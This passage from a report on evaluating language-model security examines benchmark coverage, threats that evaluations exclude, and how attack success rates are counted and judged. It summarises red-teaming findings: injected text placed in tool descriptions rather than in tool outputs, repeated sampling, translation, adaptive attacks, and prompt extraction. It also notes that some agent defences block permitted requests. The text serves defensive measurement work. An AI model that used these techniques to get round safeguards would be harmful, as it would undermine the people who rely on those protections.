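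Public test suites already fill some of these cells. *Raccoon* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether attackers can extract the confidential instructions of chatbot applications, using 14 categories of attack and the instructions of 197 real applications. By the audit's definitions, those categories include commands, deception and disguised text, so *Raccoon* would fill three cells in the row for extracted data.

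*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) measures how readily ordinary-looking requests provoke excessively long answers, which cost money and slow the service for everyone. The researchers tested nine models with nine kinds of request, limited each answer to 5,000 tokens and recorded how many answers reached 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000. For comparison, they ran the same models on a sample of normal user requests. Iyer and colleagues cite the benchmark as evidence that such attacks work but did not include it in the audit. It belongs in the cell for disrupting service by instruction. Adding both suites would raise coverage from six cells to about ten, or 42%.

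AgentDojo also measures disruption, but only as a side effect of attacks aimed at hijacking. Debenedetti and colleagues recorded how often agents still completed the user's task during an attack, and they note that this can be read as resistance to denial of service. The rate fell by 10 to 25 percentage points for most models.

The audit is still right that disruption gets little attention and needs its own measurements. One attack paper in the collection reports a correct answer that took 46 times as many reasoning tokens as it should have, and a judge who reads answers for harmful content will pass it. Iyer and colleagues propose recording the tokens, delay and cost of each request, and the service's capacity under attack. BenchOverflow records the tokens but does not test a service under load.

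The calculation also leaves out attacks during training, such as poisoning the data or planting a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off). This was a deliberate limit on the audit's scope. A suite could therefore reach all 24 cells and still give no evidence about whether someone had tampered with the model before its release.

### Many names for one attack

Attacks are harder to count than cells because researchers have no shared naming system. Iyer and colleagues found 29 names for one attack, GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model comply, so a list that treated each name as a separate attack would count it 29 times. GCG appears in 376 of the 932 papers.

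Such duplicates can lower or raise measured coverage. If testers match a suite to the list by exact name, a suite that includes GCG gets credit for one entry and seems to miss 28 others. If they recognise the synonyms but leave them in the list, the same suite gets credit for 29 entries after running one attack. Duplicates also make the field look more inventive than it is and make it hard to tell from two papers' titles whether they study the same attack.

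The number of methods in a suite depends on whether variants count separately. Mazeika and colleagues count 18 methods in HarmBench, but three are versions of GCG and two are versions of another method. Counting each family once gives 15. Which count is better depends on how differently the versions behave against a given defence.

Merging too many techniques into one type is also a risk. In the audit's taxonomy, 60 leaves each contain ten or more distinct techniques, and the leaf for subtly altered images contains 126 attacks. A suite that ran only one of those 126 would seem to cover the leaf. The audit's 2,521 attack groups are therefore best read as a count of labels after some cleaning, and 507 as the number of types one team found useful to distinguish.

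### Breadth and depth

A cell counts as covered once a suite tests anything in it. If each of HarmBench's 18 methods matched a different leaf, they would match 18 of the 364 leaves in its four cells, or 5%. Some methods, such as the collection of human-written jailbreak templates, reach more than one leaf, so the true share may be higher, but it is still far below the 100% that leaf weighting gives HarmBench in those cells.

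The number of test cases can also overstate a suite's depth. AgentDojo's 629 cases come from 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, paired within each simulated setting, and InjecAgent's 1,054 come from pairing 17 user tasks with 62 attacks. Pairing tests each attack in more situations but does not add attacks. Results can vary widely within a cell. With GPT-4o, attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting succeeded 92% of the time, while one goal in the travel setting, which required two unrelated malicious actions, never succeeded.

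A cell can also contain a weakness that most tests in it would miss. Wang and colleagues attacked a late-2023 version of GPT-3.5 that had no special instructions to protect its prompt. The best attack worked 84% of the time, but only 7% of the attack categories had any attack that worked more than half the time. A tester who tried one category at random would very likely have missed the serious weakness.

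In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested depth within the cell for hijacking by indirect injection. They used AgentDojo's tasks and changed only the location of the malicious text, placing it either in a tool's output, as in the original suite, or in the tool's description, which the model reads before choosing a tool. Gemini 3 Flash followed the text 8.8% of the time when it was in the output and 74.6% when it was in the description. GPT-4.1 followed it 54.9% of the time in the output and 6.8% in the description.

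Across 13 models, moving the text to the other location reversed the order of 35 of the 78 possible pairs, or 44.9%. Two unrelated rankings would disagree on about half the pairs on average, so the ranking from one location was a poor guide to the ranking from the other. Testing only tool outputs understated the worse of a model's two results by 9.1 percentage points on average, but the median was 1.4 because two models accounted for most of the difference. Testing only tool outputs was adequate for most of these models, but the results would not have revealed which models were the exceptions.

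The benchmarks behind the 90% coverage of agent risks are similarly narrow. Li and colleagues found nine benchmarks for multi-agent systems, the most for any category, but all nine run in simulated settings where the agents have limited tools. Seven benchmarks focus on agents' memory, but none tests whether an agent loses its safety instructions when it condenses a long history.

Sometimes a test reaches a category without really testing it. Maiorano ran the 17 probes against servers with different defences. One server limited usage but did nothing to protect sensitive information. The probes still found no leaks of that information, because the limit on requests cut them off first. If the company later relaxed the limit for its best customers, those customers could exploit the leak.

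Another of Maiorano's servers had only a filter that recognised eight kinds of suspicious phrasing. Six jailbreak probes produced no jailbreak findings against it. The filter blocked four of a larger set of 20 jailbreak templates. After a language model reworded each template five ways, the filter blocked five of the 100 reworded versions. These servers were simple stand-ins for real products, and the samples are small. But all three results concern one category on OWASP's list, and a coverage table would show the same tick for each.

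Testers cannot try every variation in every cell, so they have to choose where to test more deeply. Sakib and colleagues tried using early results to make this choice. For each model, they found which location was more vulnerable in three of AgentDojo's four settings, then attacked only that location in the fourth. They picked the more vulnerable location in 40 of 52 trials. The average attack success rate was 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for attacking only tool outputs and 46.5% for always picking the more vulnerable location. Their method therefore recovered about 72% of the risk that testing only tool outputs had missed.

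## Threats assumed away: stated and unstated exclusions

An assumed-away threat is a class of attack that testers leave out of an evaluation, whether or not they state the exclusion. The result is therefore no evidence about whether the system resists that class. Leaving a threat out can be sensible. The online shop's assistant reads only text, so its testers lose nothing by skipping attacks through images. The exclusion becomes a problem when readers assume that a good result covers attacks the testers never tried.

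Unstated exclusions are hard to notice because the reader has to know what is missing. Iyer and colleagues audited six public test suites and found no test aimed at disrupting the service in any of them, so a company that reports only a HarmBench score has excluded such attacks, whether or not it says so.

Readers can judge a result much more easily if the evaluators give every relevant attack class one of four statuses:

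- **Tested.** The testers ran attacks of this class under conditions they describe.
- **Partly tested.** They ran some attacks of this class but left out important varieties or conditions.
- **In scope but unmeasured.** The evaluators' claim extends to this class, but they have no valid result for it.
- **Declared out of scope.** The evaluators state that they make no claim about this class.

### Labels in a coverage report

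In *LLM-Attack Suite*, Politis and Pappas (2026) built these distinctions into software for testing the privacy of split language models. In these models, a user's device runs the first layers and sends the intermediate results to a server that runs the rest. An attacker who sees those results may be able to reconstruct the user's text. Besides its scores, the software produces a coverage report that marks each threat as COVERED, PARTIAL, UNMEASURED or OUT_OF_SCOPE.

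Several rules keep an untested threat from being mistaken for a defeated one. An attack that crashes does not count as a failed attack, and if no valid attack ran, the result is unmeasured. A defence can pass only if an attack of the same family has worked against an undefended version of the system. Otherwise the verdict is INSUFFICIENT_EVIDENCE, because the attack itself may have been faulty. Politis and Pappas concede that in a small sample the margin of error alone can satisfy this requirement, so readers still need to check how well the attack worked against the undefended system.

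"Unmeasured" and "out of scope" both mean that a report has no evidence about a threat, but they call for different responses. Suppose a tester reports on the online shop's assistant. If data extraction is unmeasured, the tester's overall claim is incomplete, and the shop can reasonably ask for the missing test before relying on that claim. If data extraction is out of scope, the tester may have finished the job, and the shop has to get the evidence elsewhere or decide that it can do without it.

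Changing a threat's label from "unmeasured" to "out of scope" also makes an evaluation look more complete without adding evidence, because people then calculate coverage against a shorter list. Dropping columns from the coverage grid had much the same effect for the shop. LLM-Attack Suite treats OWASP's list of risks for agents as out of scope by default, even though the software has 11 modules for attacking agents. That default is reasonable for a privacy tool but would be a poor one for somebody selling an agent.

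A coverage report can label only the threats that someone has listed. Politis and Pappas began with nine places where an attacker might observe a system, then reviewed their own threat model and added five more, including stored logs, the supply chain, and the documents and instructions that an application gives its model. A coverage report based on the original list could have had a label in every row and still omitted all five.

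### Assumptions about the attacker

Testers often exclude threats by describing an attacker who could not carry them out. The most basic assumption is how much access the attacker has. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attackers who know everything about a model's internals, attackers who see the probabilities behind its output, and attackers who see only the text. Results from the last group cannot support a claim about a model whose weights are public. *SoK* covers attackers with and without access to the internals, but excludes those who can reach the training data or fine-tune the model, because it studies jailbreaks that arise from the model's own behaviour. Its results therefore cannot show that a model would remain safe after an attacker retrained it.

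A small increase in an attacker's access can greatly increase how much text they recover. In an experiment by Politis and Pappas on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, an attacker who read what the user's device sent to the server reconstructed 13.71% of documents without error. The figure rose to 37.77% when the attacker could also read what the server sent back during training, and to 58.55% when the attacker had a copy of the device's trained layers as well.

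Politis and Pappas had already found this kind of omission in a working system. The system passed a privacy check that covered only outgoing messages, and the result was correct for an attacker who could see only those messages. Using the returning messages, Politis and Pappas could separate real data from decoys in all 4,096 cases of the main run.

Evaluations also commonly restrict the attacker's skill. FAR.AI concedes in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the announcement of its July tests, that its headline figures are optimistic because they assume a low-effort attacker. Such figures cannot support a claim about security against experts. However, a system that has withstood capable people using good tools will probably withstand most beginners using the same kinds of attack.

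An evaluation can assume an attacker budget that is too small or too large. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance of a break within one attempt for its chemical and biological tests, which alone cannot support a claim about someone who tries a hundred times. Nasr and colleagues give their attackers a large amount of computing power because they want to know whether a defence can fail at all, so their results cannot show how many real attackers have the resources to break it.

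The assumption that attackers will not adapt has the strongest evidence against it. Static attacks are fixed in advance, so a good result against them cannot support a claim about adaptive attackers, who change their attacks in response to the target's behaviour. When Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although most of the defences' developers had originally reported success rates near zero.

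### Assumptions about the attack

Many tests send one message and score one reply. Their results cannot support claims about longer conversations, in which an attacker can spread a harmful request over several messages. A single reply may also be a poor measure of harm. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on universal jailbreaks, Davies distinguishes a model that produces one toxic remark from a technique that gets a user through a harmful process requiring many interactions. A one-message test may count a jailbreak as a success even if it would fail partway through such a process.

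Some attacks on agents span more than one session, so even a long conversation cannot test for them. Chu examined ten agent security benchmarks and found none that tests an attack planted in one session and triggered in another. A good score on any of them therefore cannot support a security claim about an agent whose memory persists between sessions. Chu proposes tests with at least five session changes between when an attack is planted and when it takes effect.

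Language is easy to overlook because English is so often the default. A test in English cannot support a claim about customers who write in Polish, whose messages may get past a filter tuned on English text. Timm and colleagues include translation in their jailbreak tests, and note that the model may have had less safety training on the changed form of a request.

Restricting the input channel excludes whole groups of attackers from a test. If testers only type into a chat window, their results cannot support a claim about text that arrives through web pages, files or tools. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026), which concerns AI systems in healthcare, argues more broadly that most research on language model security examines threats to the model or its interface, often in isolation, and neglects how they combine with ordinary attacks on the surrounding platform. At the online shop,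 for example, someone who stole an employee's password could rewrite a product page that the assistant reads. A jailbreak test would not cover the theft, and an ordinary website test might not cover the assistant's response to the altered page.

Results do not carry over between kinds of harm either. Grok 4.5, for example, improved only in biology. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) leaves data privacy, where the right response depends heavily on context, out of its index, so a high score is not evidence that an assistant will protect customers' addresses.

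Many testers assume that an agent works alone. Their results cannot support claims about the security of a group of agents, because one compromised agent can pass instructions to others that trust it. The group may fail even if each agent resists the same attack from an untrusted source.

### Sorting FAR.AI's exclusions

The July 2026 report from FAR.AI is a useful case because Timm and colleagues state most of its limits. Exclusions can only be judged relative to a claim, which here is that a model's safeguards withstand people seeking help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. That is roughly what a reader of the leaderboard wants to know.

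| Matter | Status | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed jailbreaks in five harm domains, sent to hosted models | Tested | The main experiment |
| Conversations of several turns | Partly tested | Follow-up messages written in advance, with no adjustment to the model's answers |
| Images and translation | Partly tested | Present among the techniques, mixed in with many others |
| Attacks that adapt to the target | In scope but unmeasured | Deferred to later work because of their cost |
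| Accuracy and practical value of the answers | In scope but unmeasured | No direct check; more assessment planned |
| Models working as agents | Declared out of scope | Direct chat requests only |
| Other harm domains | Declared out of scope | Outside the five domains |
| Failures other than misuse | Declared out of scope | Outside the standard's purpose |

Whether adaptive attacks are out of scope or just unmeasured is debatable. Timm and colleagues "explicitly exclude" them because an adaptive attack has to search against the live model, which is practical for a handful of requests but not for thousands of combinations of attacks and requests. The attacks are out of scope for the narrow claim that a model meets version 1.0 of FAR.AI's Minimal Standard. But any wider claim about the model's security has to count them as an unmeasured threat, because someone who wants help with a weapon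 needs only a few requests and has no reason to stay within the standard.

The omission of adaptive attacks matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the two models with no universal jailbreaks in the tests. Timm and colleagues observe that adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust targets, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The testers had already established that Grok 4.5 failed, so adaptive attacks on it would only have added to that finding.

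Timm and colleagues do not make clear whether prompt injection is in scope. They recommend that test suites include it, and they list tool definitions and tool results among the parts of a model's input that an attack can alter. Yet they describe each test as a single user message, sometimes with follow-ups. Readers have to infer that attacks by outsiders on an innocent user belong with the failures other than misuse, which one more line in the scope statement would have made clear.

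FAR.AI also says in its announcement that it "deliberately held some [attacks] back", but it doesn't explain which ones or why. Secrecy about working attacks is often justified, and FAR.AI offers an unredacted report to governments, developers and established researchers. But it could have named the classes of attack without revealing any methods, so that outsiders could give each class a status.

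### Three faults in tests of agents

In an April 2026 survey of 116 papers on agent security, Chu finds three faults in how researchers evaluate agents and their defences. Most evaluations use a fixed attack strategy, most do not report how often a defence blocks legitimate behaviour, and researchers use tests of single agents in place of tests of several agents working together.

Omitting wrongly blocked actions hides lost usefulness more than it hides a threat, but it still distorts security results, because a defence that blocked everything would stop every attack. Chu gives the example of a defence that stops 95% of attacks but flags 40% of legitimate behaviour, which would make an agent useless for most work. Politis and Pappas found a real case when they tested a small model as an agent's planner. They recorded no policy violations in 20 trials, but the system also blocked all six permitted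 requests from other agents in those trials.

Chu's criticism of single-agent tests is a fair warning against applying their results to multi-agent systems. HarmBench, for example, sends requests to one model, so it cannot measure how a compromise spreads through a network of agents. Multi-agent tests do exist, however, and Chu's own list includes Colosseum, which tests for collusion among cooperating agents. The multi-agent benchmarks that Li and colleagues found were all simulated, so a lack of realism is probably a bigger problem than a lack of tests.

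Chu gives no count for any of the three faults, so it is uncertain how common they are. The recommended remedies are to report results for both fixed and adaptive attackers, report the rate of wrongly blocked actions, and test groups of agents built on different models. Reporting wrongly blocked actions is easy because it requires only a set of legitimate tasks, but good adaptive testing can take a great deal of expert time.

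### When a boundary misleads

Evaluators can reasonably leave some attacks out of a test, because nobody can try them all and a team that attempted to would learn little about any of them. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) recommends that developers begin a safeguard evaluation by stating the requirements their safeguards should meet. Without such a statement, testers cannot tell which attacks are relevant or what would count as a failure.

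A narrow boundary can also make a result easier to interpret. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) examines defences that developers wrap around a model to screen incoming requests. It excludes safety fine-tuning and output filters because they would make it harder to trace a failure to a particular assumption behind the wrapper. It uses publicly available attacks that have not been tuned to the defence. The paper argues that strength against adaptive attacks would not excuse a defence's failure against ordinary ones.

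As with FAR.AI's low bar, that reasoning works for failures but not for passes, because excluding strong attacks makes a failure more convincing and a pass less so.

Excluding a threat from an evaluation is misleading when likely attackers could carry it out more easily than the attacks the evaluation covers. For example, excluding attackers who alter the model may be reasonable for a hosted service that gives customers no such access. The same exclusion is badly misleading for a model whose weights anyone can download, because altering the model may be easier than finding a jailbreak. Evaluators should therefore justify an exclusion by what the system's likely attackers can do, since the cost of a test is a good reason not to run it but is not evidence that the threat is small.

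Evaluators also mislead readers when they state a test's limits in the methods but omit them from the headline. FAR.AI's announcement introduces the leaderboard as a ranking of safeguards "from least to most secure", but the leaderboard ranks them only by resistance to fixed jailbreaks in five domains. A caveat near the end describes the leaderboard as a floor, but people who see only the ranking will miss it. The announcement's statement that two models "held against every attack we ran" is better because anyone who repeats it will also repeat the limit.

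## Attack success rates: what they estimate and when they can be compared

People use attack success rates mainly to make comparisons. A company whose assistant has a 3% attack success rate may claim that it is safer than a competitor's at 6%, or that a new filter has halved last year's rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined such claims in jailbreak research and argue that the evidence often doesn't support them, because the two rates measure different things or measure the same thing badly. Most of their cases involve old models, so they show how measurement can go wrong but aren't evidence about current systems.

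### The quantity behind the rate

Statisticians distinguish an estimate from an estimand. A poll of 1,000 voters produces an estimate, and the estimand is the share of the whole electorate that supports a candidate. An attack success rate is also an estimate, and its estimand is the probability that a certain kind of attack would succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues define that probability through a threat model with three parts:

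- **Success criteria.** An ideal rule, s, decides whether a response to a harmful request counts as a success. It might be the verdict experts would reach by applying the company's policy.
- **Distribution of goals.** D is the mix of harmful requests that attackers make.
- **Conditions.** These cover the attacker's access, information and resources, and how the attacker builds the attack.

With P, T and M again standing for the request, the attack and the model, the estimand for a single attempt is

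a = Pr[s(M(T(P)), P) = 1], with P drawn from D.

Testers can't observe s or D directly, so they use a judge in place of s and a list of requests in place of D, and report the share of requests that the judge marks as successes. If the online shop's customers mostly try to get refunds they aren't owed, a test built from requests about nerve agents would estimate a quantity that hardly matters to the shop, however carefully the testers ran it.

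A comparison of two attack success rates is meaningful if it has conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that a difference between the two estimands would support the claim being made. For example, comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would be unfair no matter how many patients were studied. Measurement validity means that each rate accurately measures its own estimand.

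A precise definition of an unsafe response does not guarantee that an attack success rate measures safety. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a test that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus". Everyone would agree on the score, but it would be worthless as a measure of safety. Most jailbreak studies treat refusal as safety, which is a far better definition but still open to dispute.

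A comparison between two systems may not be valid even if both take the same test. If one developer has trained its model on the test's requests, the test no longer measures the same thing for both. Sometimes a fair comparison needs different tests. For example, tests of an assistant that serves Canadians in English and French need requests and judges suited to each language, although the definition of harm should be the same.

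### How counting rules change the quantity

"Attack success rate" usually means the share of goals achieved, although the name suggests the share of attacks that succeed. When testers attack each goal several times, they need a rule for combining the outcomes, and the choice of rule changes what the rate estimates.

| Counting rule | What the rate means |
|---|---|
| One attempt | Share of goals achieved by a single response |
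| Average over attempts | Share of all attempts that succeed |
| Any of K attempts | Share of goals achieved at least once in K responses |
| Any attack on a list | Share of goals achieved by at least one of the listed attacks |
| Best single attack | Success rate of whichever one attack does best across all goals |

The same name can refer to different rules for calculating the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues found that one paper used "Top-1" for success by any of several attacks, while another used it for the best single attack. Some researchers now separate the rules. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, defines an average rate and an any-of-N rate as two metrics. Tests of agents add further variation. *SoK: When Safe Agents Fail Together*, a survey of security in multi-agent systems, found that the 13 of 44 works that calculate an attack success rate differ in what they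 count and in what qualifies as success. It recommends names such as "per-message" or "per-run" rate.

The number of attempts can matter enormously. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the probability of at least one success is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for 10, 63% for 100 and 98% for 392. This increase comes only from the number of attempts, because the model is equally vulnerable on each one.

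The formula applies to one request at a time, and applying it to an average rate can give a badly wrong result. Suppose two assistants each have a one-attempt success rate of 1%. For the first, every harmful request has a 1% chance of working on each attempt. For the second, one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do. After 392 attempts per request, the any-of-K rate is 98% for the first assistant and still 1% for the second. An attacker who has a particular goal and is willing to keep trying would therefore much prefer the first.

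Either rule can be appropriate. If the shop's assistant reads each incoming email once, the one-attempt rate describes an attacker who sends a single email. The any-of-K rate better describes a customer who can press "regenerate" repeatedly. The right K depends on the attacker's resources, which the next section covers.

### Published comparisons that mixed the rules

Huang and colleagues reported in 2023 that their jailbreak method had a success rate of 0.89 against a version of Llama 2, compared with 0.31 for GCG, an automated search attack, and concluded that their method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues traced how each rate was produced. The new method tried 49 settings of the model's text generation and sampled eight responses under each, for a total of 392 responses per request. A scoring model then selected the most promising response for the judge. For GCG, the researchers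 ran 500 search steps and then generated only one response.

The new method's rate of 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while GCG's 0.31 is the share that succeed on a single attempt. We cannot tell from these rates which method is better, because a request with a 1% chance of success per attempt would almost certainly count as a success under the rule used for the new method. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using the intermediate attacks it had produced.

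Chouldechova and colleagues then checked whether the generation settings had made the model more vulnerable. They sampled 49 responses to each of 100 requests under every setting. On the 13-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt rate stayed at around 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), but the any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. For many requests the chance of success had fallen, but more requests had moved from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance per attempt becomes a much larger one over 49 attempts. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from combining random output with many attempts. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the one-attempt rate rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings may have had some effect of their own there.

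Sending a plain request repeatedly can also work about as well as a jailbreak. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 attempts per request, with a baseline that sent the plain request only once. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, and 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88% against that model, and most had scored below 60%. The jailbreaks may have owed much of their success to the number of attempts.

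The 0.83 figure should be read with some caution because the two studies used different judges, and the repeated sampling used a temperature of 2.0, which is far above normal settings and tends to produce rambling text that may confuse a judge. Many of the 160 requests were also not very harmful.

In a more recent experiment that avoids the extreme temperature, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 plain harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model 100 times each, at the default temperature of a popular program for running models. With one response per request, none of the 50 succeeded according to any of three judges. With 100 responses, the success rate was 100% according to a judge that looks only for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a language model following written criteria. One of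 the researchers read the responses and informally estimated the rate at 42%. Repetition still raises the success rate under stricter judging, but only by about half as much as under the refusal-phrase judge.

Nguyen and colleagues also showed that changing the number of attempts can reverse a ranking. Against the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rephrases the request scored 64%, and an attack that wraps it in fiction scored 32%. The rephrasing attack could generate up to 25 responses per request, while the fiction attack could generate only one. When both could generate up to five, the rephrasing attack fell to 16% and the fiction attack rose to 66%. The rephrasing attack was also cut from five starting points to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal. Because they ran the experiment only once and on small models, Nguyen and colleagues don't claim statistical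 significance.

The same ambiguity arises when an attack has several configurations. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested nine configurations of one attack on 100 requests to the model Mistral-7B. The best configuration succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, but at least one configuration succeeded on 88%. All three figures are correct, and Maple and colleagues recommend publishing all of them, because a defender who fixes only what the best configuration exposed would miss requests that succeed only with the others.

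Their average is the least useful of the three. It depends on which configurations the researchers included, so adding a few ineffective ones would lower it without making the model more secure. Attackers also don't choose configurations at random. The share of requests for which at least one configuration succeeds is easier to interpret, provided the judge is reliable.

### Requests that break no rule

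Even when attack success rates are counted by the same rules, a rate is invalid if the "harmful" requests are harmless. Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests to violate the usage policies of major AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. Between 31% and 52% of the plain requests succeeded on the first attempt, depending on the model, and in some categories the rate reached 80% or more, so either the models were very unsafe or the requests were flawed.

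Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many that a model could properly answer, such as one in the adult content category that asked for tips on using dating apps. They also compared all ten requests about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time, which prohibited political campaigning and lobbying, including campaign material aimed at specific demographic groups. Complying would clearly have broken the policy for one request and clearly would not have for two, while the other seven were borderline.

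Many of the requests were questions about whether the model could do something forbidden, and they left out the details it would need to do it. A model that answered "yes, tell me more about your campaign" had produced no campaign material. In the examples Junjie Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the one request that was a clear violation.

Their study reported success rates above 0.80 for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the highest of any category, and presented this as a failure to enforce an explicit ban. The audit removes most of the basis for that conclusion. It covers only ten requests and involves some judgement about what a policy means, but two of the ten would not be violations even if every borderline case counted as one.

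Requests that measure harm poorly distort some comparisons more than others. The 0.83 for repeated sampling and the 0.88 for the best jailbreak came from the same 160 requests, so they can still be compared to some extent, though neither is a good measure of harm. Comparisons between categories are less reliable. If the requests about adult content are mild and those about hate speech are extreme, a higher success rate for adult content may only reflect an easier test. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to giving one class a beginner's exam and another a graduate one. Comparing categories would make sense if both sets of requests were samples of what people ask a deployed system, because the rates would then describe its behaviour in use.

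### What a judge's errors do to the rate

A judge can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a real success, or it can count a failed attack as a success. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. With one attempt per request, a fraction a of the attacks really succeed, and the judge counts TPR × a of them. A fraction 1 − a fail, and the judge adds FPR × (1 − a) by mistake. The expected attack success rate is therefore

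E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally secure systems can get different scores. For both systems, a = 0.5 and the judge is right 80% of the time. The expected rate is nevertheless 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. Only one pair of error rates for each system fits those numbers:

- For A, TPR is 0.76 and FPR is 0.16, so the rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46.
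- For B, TPR is 0.90 and FPR is 0.30, so the rate is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

The difference arises only because the judge is more likely to score B's responses as successes. Its overall accuracy is the same for both, so publishing that accuracy would not reveal the problem. Testing more requests would only make the false difference look more certain.

Something similar seems to have happened with real models. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux et al., 2025) reanalysed a comparison of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to the automated judge, o1 responded safely to 87.5% and Claude to 78.9%, a difference that would arise by chance only about 0.4% of the time if the models were equally safe. Human reviewers put the figures at 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The judge had understated Claude's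 safety by 11 percentage points and o1's by less than five, so most of the apparent gap on the public data came from the judge. Beyer and colleagues read the automated results off a chart, and they accept the original study's overall conclusion because it also relied on larger internal datasets.

Judges' errors also vary between attacks. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, translating requests into less common languages succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to the judge that looks for refusal phrases, and in 4 of 150 (2.7%) according to the language model with written criteria. The attack ranked first of eight under the first judge and last under the second. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's final responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, without refusing or giving any help.

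### Low success rates and repeated attempts

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If no attack works at all, the expected rate equals the judge's false positive rate. Suppose that a judge with the error rates of FAR.AI's automated judges (2.3% of failures wrongly counted, 23.6% of successes missed) produced the invented company's 3%. Rearranging the formula then gives

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (0.03 − 0.023) / (0.764 − 0.023) ≈ 0.009.

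The true rate would be about 1%, and most of the reported successes would be false positives. A competitor's reported 6% would correspond to a true rate of about 5%, so the gap between the companies would be wider than it looked. If the judge's false positive rate were slightly higher than 2.3% for the first company, that company's true rate could be zero.

Repeated attempts make judge errors more serious because each response gives the judge another chance to count a failed attack as a success. The formula for any-of-K success applies to these false positives too. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a judge that counts 1% of failures as successes, with errors independent of one another. Over 50 attempts per request, it would report success on 39.5% of requests even if no attack had worked. Real errors are probably less independent, since a judge that misclassifies one response may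 misclassify similar ones. Even so, checking a judge on single responses is not enough when the published rate uses an any-of-K rule.

Human labels suggest that this has distorted real results. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people judged only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. In one comparison, an attack that samples very many responses went from the highest success rate to the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives.

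Their correction multiplies the reported rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. This removes false positives but does not restore the successes the judge missed. In the one-attempt case the result is TPR × a, which is below the true rate a whenever the judge misses any successes. The correction is a reasonable way to test whether an attack is as effective as claimed, but a company could not safely use it to show that its own system is secure.

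### How accurate judges are

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also concludes that judges do little better than chance on the results of attacks. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45% for one combination of model and attack. But Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, found the same classifier 88.3% accurate on 400 human-labelled responses.

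The choice of responses explains much of the difference. Mu's sample included refusals, but every response in the first study had already been flagged by a judge, which removed nearly all the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The near-chance result therefore describes performance on hard cases, and the same judge would be much more accurate overall on a test in which most responses are refusals. Because a judge's accuracy depends on the responses it is tested on, researchers cannot assume that the accuracy measured in one test applies to another.

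Mu compared six judges on the same two sets of labels. JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each, performed best. It was 92.3% accurate on the first set and 95.2% on the second, with false positive rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. Its designers also created the first set, which may have favoured it, but it came first on the second set too.

The second set, of 330 responses without refusals, shows that a judge can estimate the overall success rate fairly well while misjudging many individual responses. One of the weaker judges, from JailbreakBench, was 85.5% accurate. Its published scores imply that it flagged 85 responses, of which 55 were real successes, and missed another 18. It would have reported a success rate of 26% when the true rate was 22%. These rates are close only because many of its errors cancelled out. More than a third of the successes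 it reported were false, and on a sample with fewer real successes its overall rate would have been much further from the true one.

A judge's definition of success can affect the measured success rate as much as its mistakes do. *COPEX* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on models connected to tools, scored the same six attacks with fixed rules and with a language model. The language model gave a higher success rate for all four models tested, but that difference alone does not show which method was right. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) reports that the rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack, and proposes a judge that avoids false positives even if it misses some successes. Such a judge suits a researcher who wants to prove that an attack works, but not a company that wants to show its system is safe, because each missed success makes the system look safer than it is.

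### Correcting for judge error

Researchers can estimate a judge's error rates by having people label a sample of the same kind of responses, then correct the result with the rearranged formula. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes this method for automated judging in general, with confidence intervals that account for uncertainty in both the test and the human-labelled sample.

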